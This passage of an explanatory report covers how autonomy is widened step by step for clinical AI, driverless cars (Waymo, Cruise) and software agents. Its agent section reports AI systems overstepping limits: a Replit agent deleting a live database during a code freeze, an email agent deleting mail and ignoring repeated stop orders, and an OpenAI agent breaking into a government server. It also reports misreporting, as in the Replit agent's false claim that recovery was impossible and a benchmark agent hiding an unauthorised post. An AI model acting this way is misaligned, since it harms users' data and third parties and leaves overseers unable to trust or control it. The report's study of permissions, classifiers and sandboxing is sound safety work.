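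If the AI chooses a single dose at each decision, a patient who ever got a different dose has a weight of zero. A decision every four hours means 18 decisions over three days. If doctors match the AI 80% of the time at each decision, independently, about 1.8% of patients match throughout, or 300 out of 17,000. If doctors match it half the time, only 1 patient in 262,144 does, so the records would probably contain nobody treated as the AI recommends. The estimate is therefore most reliable for an AI that does nearly what doctors already do.

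The team's main precaution was to restrict the AI to treatments that doctors had given reasonably often in similar cases. This works like a confirmed safe set based on past practice, and it has the same disadvantage as SafeOpt's safe set, because the AI can't choose a better treatment if doctors hardly ever tried it.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later defined four hazardous situations, such as giving too little vasopressor to a patient with very low blood pressure. On past records, the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of these situations, with no clear difference in the fourth. This tests its advice against known dangers but doesn't show whether following that advice would help more patients survive.

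*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a prospective test of a related system, which sets insulin doses, in 16 hospital patients. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the trial had no comparison group, and hospital care often lowers blood sugar anyway. Insulin dosing is also easier to test than sepsis treatment, because a blood sugar reading shows within hours whether a dose was wrong, while there is still time to correct it.

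## Driverless cars: widening where and when they may drive

California has regulated self-driving cars since 2014 and removes human supervision in stages, as Utah later did with prescriptions. Each stage widens the car's *operating domain*, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which it may drive. Unlike patients who use Doctronic, pedestrians don't choose whether to be around these cars.

### California's three permits

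The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits, which a company must earn one after another. The first allows testing with a trained driver at the wheel, the second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third allows a public service. A separate state commission decides whether the company may charge passengers.

A permit can be narrow. In September 2021 the DMV allowed Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, to offer rides only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 mph. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. Both could drive in rain and light fog.

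California revised its rules in April 2026. A company must now complete 50,000 test miles in each of the first two stages (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Heavy trucks, which the state used to bar, need 500,000 miles per stage. A company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. It needs a modified permit when it makes certain changes, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

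California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. The DMV can therefore shrink an operating domain without suspending the whole permit.

Fifty thousand miles of driving is weak evidence that a car is safe. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car with ten times that rate would have a 15% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. A car involved in deaths at 100 times the human rate would have a 95% chance of driving that far without a death. Most of the evidence for safety therefore has to come from the safety case. The DMV can revoke a permit if a car poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington points out that the rules don't define the term.

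### From a Phoenix suburb to the freeway

Waymo began testing cars with nobody at the wheel in 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and little rain. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin in 2024 and Atlanta in 2025.

Waymo added freeway rides late in its expansion, first for employees and then, from November 2025, for the public. Freeways have no crossings or traffic lights, but a crash at 70 mph involves four times the energy of one at 35 mph. Stopping in the lane, often a reasonable fallback on a city street, can cause a crash on a freeway.

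Driving in snow is a further step. Waymo has tested in snowy places such as Michigan, but it acknowledges that the cities in its published crash record have no appreciable snowfall.

Waymo tests each new combination of hardware and software against its own acceptance criteria. One method is to replay real crashes in simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also compares the software's reactions with those of a simulated driver who is unimpaired and attentive. It includes the results in a safety case, which it completes before a release carries passengers without a driver.

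Waymo sets the pass marks itself. It uses crash statistics from the road afterwards, to check whether its earlier judgement was right.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
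|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. All the rates count vehicles involved in crashes, whoever was at fault.

The human figures come from police records in the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

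The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent group funded by insurers, found a similar result for injuries after examining about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

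One criticism is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo partly answers this by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than all drivers. No such comparison exists for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Other limits matter more for expansion. The figures combine many versions of the software, so years of good driving could obscure a bad new release. They also provide very little evidence about freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Other companies need not publish their mileage, which makes their crash rates impossible to calculate. IIHS considers federal data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

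### Why miles alone can't justify a new stage

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death for 95% confidence that its rate is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

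Even a much safer car would often fail this test.

| True death rate of the car | Chance of no death in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One tenth of the human rate | 74% |

A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's fleet must have reached 275 million miles in July 2026, since earlier in the year it was already driving over 4 million miles a week. But it has not passed RAND's test, because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

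The test also can't serve as an entry requirement, because a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles on public roads before being allowed to drive on them. If every new city, type of road and kind of weather needed its own proof, no fleet could expand.

### Using one stage to support the next

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how likely a fleet is to get through a limited next stage without a mishap, given a clean record so far. This is easier than proving that a car is as safe as a human driver over its whole life, which the paper doesn't attempt.

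Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, starts with a probability that the car has no fault that could cause a mishap. This probability comes from evidence such as simulations and closed-track tests. Suppose it is 80%, and the fleet then drives 1 million miles without a mishap. The team wants to know the chance that the fleet will drive another 3 million miles without a mishap.

A car without a fault is certain to manage it. For a faulty car, the answer depends on how often the fault causes trouble, which nobody knows. If s is the chance that a faulty car gets through the first million miles, the chance of 3 million more clean miles is

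(0.8 + 0.2 × s⁴) / (0.8 + 0.2 × s).

The top line is the chance that all 4 million miles are clean, and the bottom line is the chance that the first million are.

| Chance s that a faulty car gets through the first million miles | Probability of no fault after a clean first million | Chance of 3 million more clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 98% |
| 61% | 87% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 97% |

A fault that often causes mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a very rare fault probably won't cause any in the next stage either. The worst case is a fault somewhere between the two. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would require the team to say how likely each value of s is. The conservative method assumes the worst value, so the team can claim 90% confidence without guessing those probabilities.

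The distance a fleet may drive grows with its record of driving without mishaps. Bishop and colleagues describe a fleet with one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If those 13 car-months pass without a mishap, they give 90% confidence in another 39 without one. Nine cars would take 4.3 months to drive those 39 car-months, but 27 cars would take only about six weeks. This matters for Waymo, which reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

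Requiring 95% confidence instead of 90% would cut the next stage for the fleet in the table from about 3 million additional miles to about 1 million. A 10% chance of a mishap is tolerable only if "mishap" means something like a dented bumper or a near miss.

The method also depends on the initial 80%. To be 95% confident about a stage 100 times longer than the record so far, a team must already be about 95% sure that the car has no fault, so the record adds almost nothing. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) warns that such prior judgements can be badly wrong, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

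Few engineers would believe that a car on public roads has no dangerous faults, so for a small test fleet, Bishop and colleagues instead assume a very low accident rate of one per 100 million km. This barely changes the result over the first million kilometres, but the approximation gets worse as the fleet drives further.

### When the software or the roads change

The calculation assumes that the chance of a mishap stays the same from one mile to the next. A software update, a new city or the first snowfall can suddenly change that chance. The argument also fails after a mishap caused by the software, because the mishap proves there is a fault.

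A driverless car's safety record can still be useful evidence after its driving conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much of a winter driving record could count towards summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, because difficult situations made up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure counted as only about 120 summer ones.

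Waymo's expansion into snow would instead move from easier conditions to harder ones, and nobody could reasonably start with 90% confidence that an icy road is no more dangerous than a dry one. The analysis also keeps the software fixed and leaves updates for future work.

Engineers can repeat a set of test scenarios after every update, but they can't repeat millions of miles of driving in traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes choosing scenarios from real traffic data and calculating how confident a tester can be that the car won't fail in scenarios that fall between those tested. Like SafeOpt, the method treats a passed test as evidence about similar cases, so it needs a sound measure of similarity. It also can't account for a hazard that the scenarios leave out.

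### Cruise: a safe response in the wrong situation

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in the city centre. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. A few moments later it drove forward about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

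The second movement was a fallback. After a minor collision, a car that stays in its lane can block traffic and cause another crash, so Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over in some cases. According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. It had lost track of the woman, so it did not detect that she was under the car.

A balancing robot's fallback can fail by starting too late, but Cruise's ran as designed and failed because the car had misjudged what happened. Pulling over is safe only when the car has correctly identified what it hit and where that person or object is now. When it can't identify these, staying still is usually safer on a city street, and Cruise updated its software so that its cars would stay still in similar crashes.

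Cruise estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test stage would have had at most a 0.5% chance of including one, so to find the problem in advance, someone would have had to imagine the situation and test it deliberately.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. By the DMV's account, the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm it hired found that Cruise's staff had not told officials about the dragging. The company kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to the first stage.

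Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Staged permission relies on the company to report what goes wrong, and the DMV could not judge the risk without the most important fact about the crash.

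### Waymo and the school buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while picking up or dropping off children. In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars were already programmed to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and the car drove on.

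The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. Waymo's pre-release tests had not caught the fault. Its engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. In December the company formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Waymo's driverless cars continued to pass school buses illegally, and by January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses only a month earlier.

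NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The software then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

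The November update could not have prevented this, because the mistake came from the person the software consulted. Theories of learning from a mentor usually assume that the mentor knows a safe action, but in this case the car would have been safer without requesting help.

Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, so people also break this law often. But one fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars at once. None of the known violations caused a collision, so the problem didn't show up in the crash record.

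School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, Education Week (2026) reported. Waymo refused to suspend service, saying its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later changes may have worked, but schools were on summer holiday for part of that period.

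### People who never agreed to take part

A Waymo passenger has chosen to take part, like a volunteer in a drug trial. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged and the children boarding buses in Austin had not, and they could have opted out only by staying off the streets.

It is impossible to ask every road user for consent, and no one does so before a teenager is licensed to drive. Defenders of driverless cars add that pedestrians never agreed to the risk they already face from human drivers. If the new cars lower that risk, the people exposed to them benefit too. Waymo's figures support this, with 7 crashes that injured pedestrians compared with about 93 expected at the human rate.

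A car can be safer on average and still put a particular group in new danger. If it is safer for most pedestrians but drives past stopped school buses, it moves some of the risk onto children. Adding up the benefits doesn't settle whether that is fair. It helps if the people exposed have a representative who can object. The school districts did object, but they could only ask for changes, not require them.

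Crashes involving children are also hard to judge one at a time. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 mph, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, a human driver would probably have hurt the child more, but the estimate comes from Waymo's own model.

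### The cost of waiting

Waiting for stronger proof also leads to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. Another RAND study compared releasing driverless cars when they were slightly safer than people with waiting years until they were much safer. Early release usually saved more lives, partly because cars on the road improve with experience. Waymo cites this study to argue for expanding now. The company estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days at 4 million miles a week.

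The argument is strong for the service Waymo already runs, where there is good evidence of fewer injuries. It is weaker for a first winter in the snow, because RAND's comparison assumed that the cars were already safer than people, and nobody yet knows whether that is true of a new stage. A bad early crash can also delay the technology, as it did when Cruise's cars disappeared from San Francisco within weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

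The harm from caution also depends on how much driving it prevents. Stopping Waymo's whole fleet for a month would lead to about four more serious crashes, by the company's estimate, if people drove those miles instead. Suppose a city's fleet drives 200,000 miles a week, and a ban during school travel hours removes a quarter of them. If the cars have 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles than human drivers, having people drive those 50,000 miles each week would lead to about one more serious crash every two years. A ban of a few weeks, while engineers test a fix, would add very little risk.

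## Software agents: which actions may be taken without asking

A software agent is a language-model-based program that carries out tasks such as sorting email, editing files or running commands on a server. Nobody can list everything an agent might do with a mailbox, so its confirmed safe set is mostly a set of permissions, unlike a driverless car's operating domain, which a regulator can draw on a map. Users usually give these permissions in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. An instruction to "clear out the old files", for example, leaves unclear how old the files must be and whether a colleague's folder is included.

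### Untested, unauthorised and irreversible

An agent may lack permission to take an action whose effects are well understood, such as deleting an email.

| Action | Untested? | Unauthorised? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a new script on a spare copy of some data | Yes | No | No |
| Moving emails to the trash after an order to wait | No | Yes | Not for some weeks |
| Sending a message that the user asked for | No | No | Yes |
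| Running a new script on a live database during a freeze, with no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unknown effects, missing permission and irreversibility need different remedies. Testing a script on a copy shows what it does but doesn't give the agent permission to run it on the original. Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it, so a user can't authorise an agent to enter a stranger's computer. A backup makes a deletion reversible, but it doesn't help once someone has read a message the agent sent.

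### Replit: a database deleted during a code freeze

Replit is an online service whose agent writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with it and had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during the freeze.

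Lemkin asked whether he could roll the database back to an earlier version. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that this would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. In his own post, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had described all versions as destroyed and that the rollback "did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. Anyone who needs to know whether an action is reversible should test the recovery tool beforehand rather than ask the agent afterwards.

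According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also generated the explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its behaviour without access to what caused that behaviour.

According to Replit's description, quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers the user's edits, the agent's edits, the database and the conversation with the agent. Going back to the moment before a mistake therefore also removes good work done since.

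Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating the development database from the live one, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. The separation matters most because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction. During the freeze, the agent had been told not to touch the live data but could still delete it.

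### OpenClaw: an instruction lost from memory

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used the open-source agent OpenClaw to manage email. She told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her real inbox in February 2026, it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

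In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she attributed the problem to *compaction*, in which the program saves space by replacing the older part of a long conversation with a summary. She thought the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction and that the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

A screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, and over the next three minutes told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. It kept running commands, including one with the comment "Nuclear option" that was meant to trash everything older than 15 February except what was on a list to keep. She had to run to the computer and kill the processes there.

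The weeks of good behaviour were evidence that the agent could handle small inboxes, but they could not reveal a fault that appears when the conversation grows too long for the agent's context window. Similarly, single doses in the Rennes drug trial revealed little about the effects of repeated doses.

Yue could probably have recovered the messages, because the commands moved them to the trash, and Gmail, the service in the screenshot, normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologized to her afterwards and promised that it would not happen again, but this did not reduce its access to her mail. With read-only access, the agent could have made the same suggestions but could not have deleted anything, however much of the conversation it lost.

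### OpenAI: a research task that became a break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal version that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. In an email to the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created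 a small test file and read it back.

The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the prime minister said no personal information was believed to have been involved "at this stage". An administrator can remove a test file, but the agent had also retrieved non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), and nobody can undo that.

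OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The task permitted the agent to look for information, but not to break into a server to get it. OpenAI could not have permitted the break-in either, because the server belonged to someone else. The agent was connected to real websites, whereas the simulated robots in earlier sections could break only simulated objects while they learned.

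OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed the agency at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). White describes them as stronger security protocols and internal measures against rogue agents (*OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and has used the case to argue for an AI safety law in 2027.

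Accidental deletions continued elsewhere after Replit's changes. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident database, summarises reports from several developers that the model had deleted files and whole working databases without permission.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not how often they do. Zhang, Li and colleagues from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured the rate under test conditions in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026). They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The tasks cover ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and health care.

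Each task has three parts:

- the user's instruction
- the conditions for counting the task as complete
- one or more actions that the instruction does not authorise

In one task, a user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and allows it to consult an online forum. The user has not authorised it to post there from their account. In one run, the agent posted a reply that contained sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. It would have received full marks on a test that checked only whether it had solved the problem.

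The test environment did not block the unauthorised action, but the agent could always complete the task without it. The agent could question a simulated user, who answered honestly but did not mention the limits unless asked.

The team tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs, and agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of them. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

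| Comparison | Share of runs that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm, or does not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task, or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be chance. The third row suggests that protection against hackers would leave most of the problem unsolved, because agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures than in response to planted commands. Three of the models completed about 95% of their tasks, but across the 24 combinations there was no correlation between completing tasks and staying within authority.

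The last row shows an association, which may not be causal. Agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see, and those tasks might have gone better anyway. The association remained after the team adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Even if asking caused the whole difference, an agent that always asked would still have exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs, because it can ask about one action and overstep with another.

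The 19.2% rate can't be applied to everyday use, because the tasks come from cases that had already gone wrong and so are more likely to prompt unauthorised actions than ordinary work is. Even for these tasks, the figure may be too low, because the team counted only the unauthorised actions it had listed beforehand. An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so they were unlikely to reproduce a failure like Yue's, which depended on a long conversation.

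The rate also gives every overstep the same weight, whether the agent publishes secret code or reacts to a message with a thumbs-up. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in the study, yet developers reported that it had deleted their databases.

### One task and five safeguards

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 50 GB on an office server. The agent finds 30 GB of temporary files and a 25 GB folder called "old_backup". Despite its name, the folder holds the only copy of last year's invoices. The agent plans to delete both and email the staff about it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case, a test by Yubin Qu and colleagues in which a coding agent, asked to clean up, removed the only copy of a file of live passwords.

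**Lists of allowed actions.** The owner could let the agent read anything but delete only from the temporary folder. The agent could then measure the folders and remove the 30 GB without asking, and the server would block the other deletion. Such a list works even if the agent forgets its instructions. The list has to specify places as well as commands, because a delete command that clears rubbish from one folder could destroy invoices in another.

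Broad categories of action, such as sending or deleting, are too coarse for deciding what an agent may do without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Spending, sending and deleting each included both kinds, so allowing all sending would have permitted some overreach, and forbidding it would have blocked actions the agent needed to take.

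The agent could ask for approval with a prompt such as "Delete old_backup (25 GB)?" The folder sounds redundant, so the user clicks yes. A prompt stating that none of the files exist anywhere else would be far more useful, but someone has to program the check for other copies.

Prompts also wear people out. Reading 100 of them properly, at 20 seconds each, takes over half an hour. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts, so a harmful request arrives in the middle of a long run of harmless ones. This figure alone doesn't prove that people click without reading, since most requests may well deserve approval.

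**Automatic classification by risk.** A second model can judge each action and stop only the risky ones. Anthropic's version allows reading and ordinary edits within a project and sends all other actions to a classifier. The company reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In the office example, the classifier would receive a request to free space and a command to delete an old backup, and the command would appear to fit the request perfectly. Like the prescription AI in Utah, the classifier can't act on information it doesn't have.

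**Isolated copies.** The agent could first carry out its plan on a copy of the server. If someone then ran the invoicing program on the copy, the program would fail there and the original would be intact. Replit applied the same idea when it separated its databases. Anthropic found that confining its coding agent to chosen folders and internet addresses cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. But a copy can't stop an email from reaching real people, and it would not have contained the Medicare agent unless OpenAI had also cut the agent off from the live internet.

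The server could make the deletion reversible by moving the folder to a trash area instead of erasing it. Files in the trash still take up space, so in this example the owner needs separate storage for them. The agent must not be able to delete what is in that storage, or one mistake could remove both the folder and the copy. Somebody also has to notice the mistake before the trash is emptied. If nobody opens the invoices until a tax return is due in six months, a 30-day limit on the trash is too short.

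The five work best together:

| Action | How the system handles it | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the folders | On the allowed list | No |
| Delete temporary files | Allowed in that folder only | No |
| Remove "old_backup" | Moves it to separate storage | Only before the final deletion |
| Email the staff | Writes a draft | Yes |

The user now answers one question during the task, about the irreversible action, and another months later, when there is more time to look.

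### When a question is worth asking

The theorems about mentors assume a penalty for asking and a mentor who gives a safe answer. With an office agent, it is possible to put rough numbers on both sides. Suppose a question costs the user one minute and a wrong deletion costs ten hours of work, or 600 minutes. If the user would always spot a mistake, asking is worthwhile when the chance p that the deletion is wrong satisfies

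p × 600 > 1,

so when p is above about 0.17%. With a backup that makes the mistake a five-minute repair, the limit rises to 20%. A backup therefore removes the need for most questions about deletions.

If the user spots only half of the mistakes, asking prevents half as much harm, and both limits double. Asking too often can reduce the share of mistakes the user spots, because each unnecessary prompt makes the user slightly less likely to read the next one carefully.

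The same numbers determine how long a record the agent needs before it can stop asking. For 95% confidence that p is below 0.17%, it needs about 1,800 deletions in a row without a mistake. With the backup, 14 are enough. Either record counts only if somebody would have noticed a mistake, and an approval shows only that the user did not object. The old record is weaker evidence if the model is new or the inbox is much larger.

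These sums leave out harm to other people. The time OpenAI's engineers would have saved by not answering a question does not justify entering a government server.

### How developers say autonomy should grow

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. It asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible.

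The company also writes that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers irrevocable grants of power to AI a much more serious step and wants to avoid them for now. This extends the idea of irreversible harm from actions to permissions. Whoever gives an agent too much freedom can normally take some of it back, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

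OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. That understanding should let them use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover, while remaining subject to human oversight.

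A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had already introduced the *scope of autonomy*, an agreed statement of which goals an agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it should pause. It also required a timer or similar mechanism that stops the agent unless someone renews its permission, much like Utah's cap on prescription renewals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases.

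Relying on an agent's judgment is riskiest in difficult cases. An agent that infers what a user would want can finish a job without asking many questions, but it can also wrongly infer that someone who asked for suggestions about an inbox wants it emptied. Zhang and colleagues found no overall benefit from more reasoning in the four models they tested, which is some evidence that better reasoning alone won't solve this problem.

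The companies are much less exact about what evidence would justify more freedom than Utah was when it set pass marks for Legion Health's AI. Anthropic's constitution refers to growing trust and to better ways for people and AI systems to verify what the other tells them, but it sets no error rate or number of trials. A single figure for all actions might not be much use anyway, since an agent could deserve full freedom to sort files and none to send payments. A developer could still set a pass mark for each kind of action, with a stricter one for actions that can't be undone.

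Users also widen permissions themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the increase in sessions without approvals may have occurred because people whose agents caused damage stopped using the product.

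### Whether agents should ask more or less

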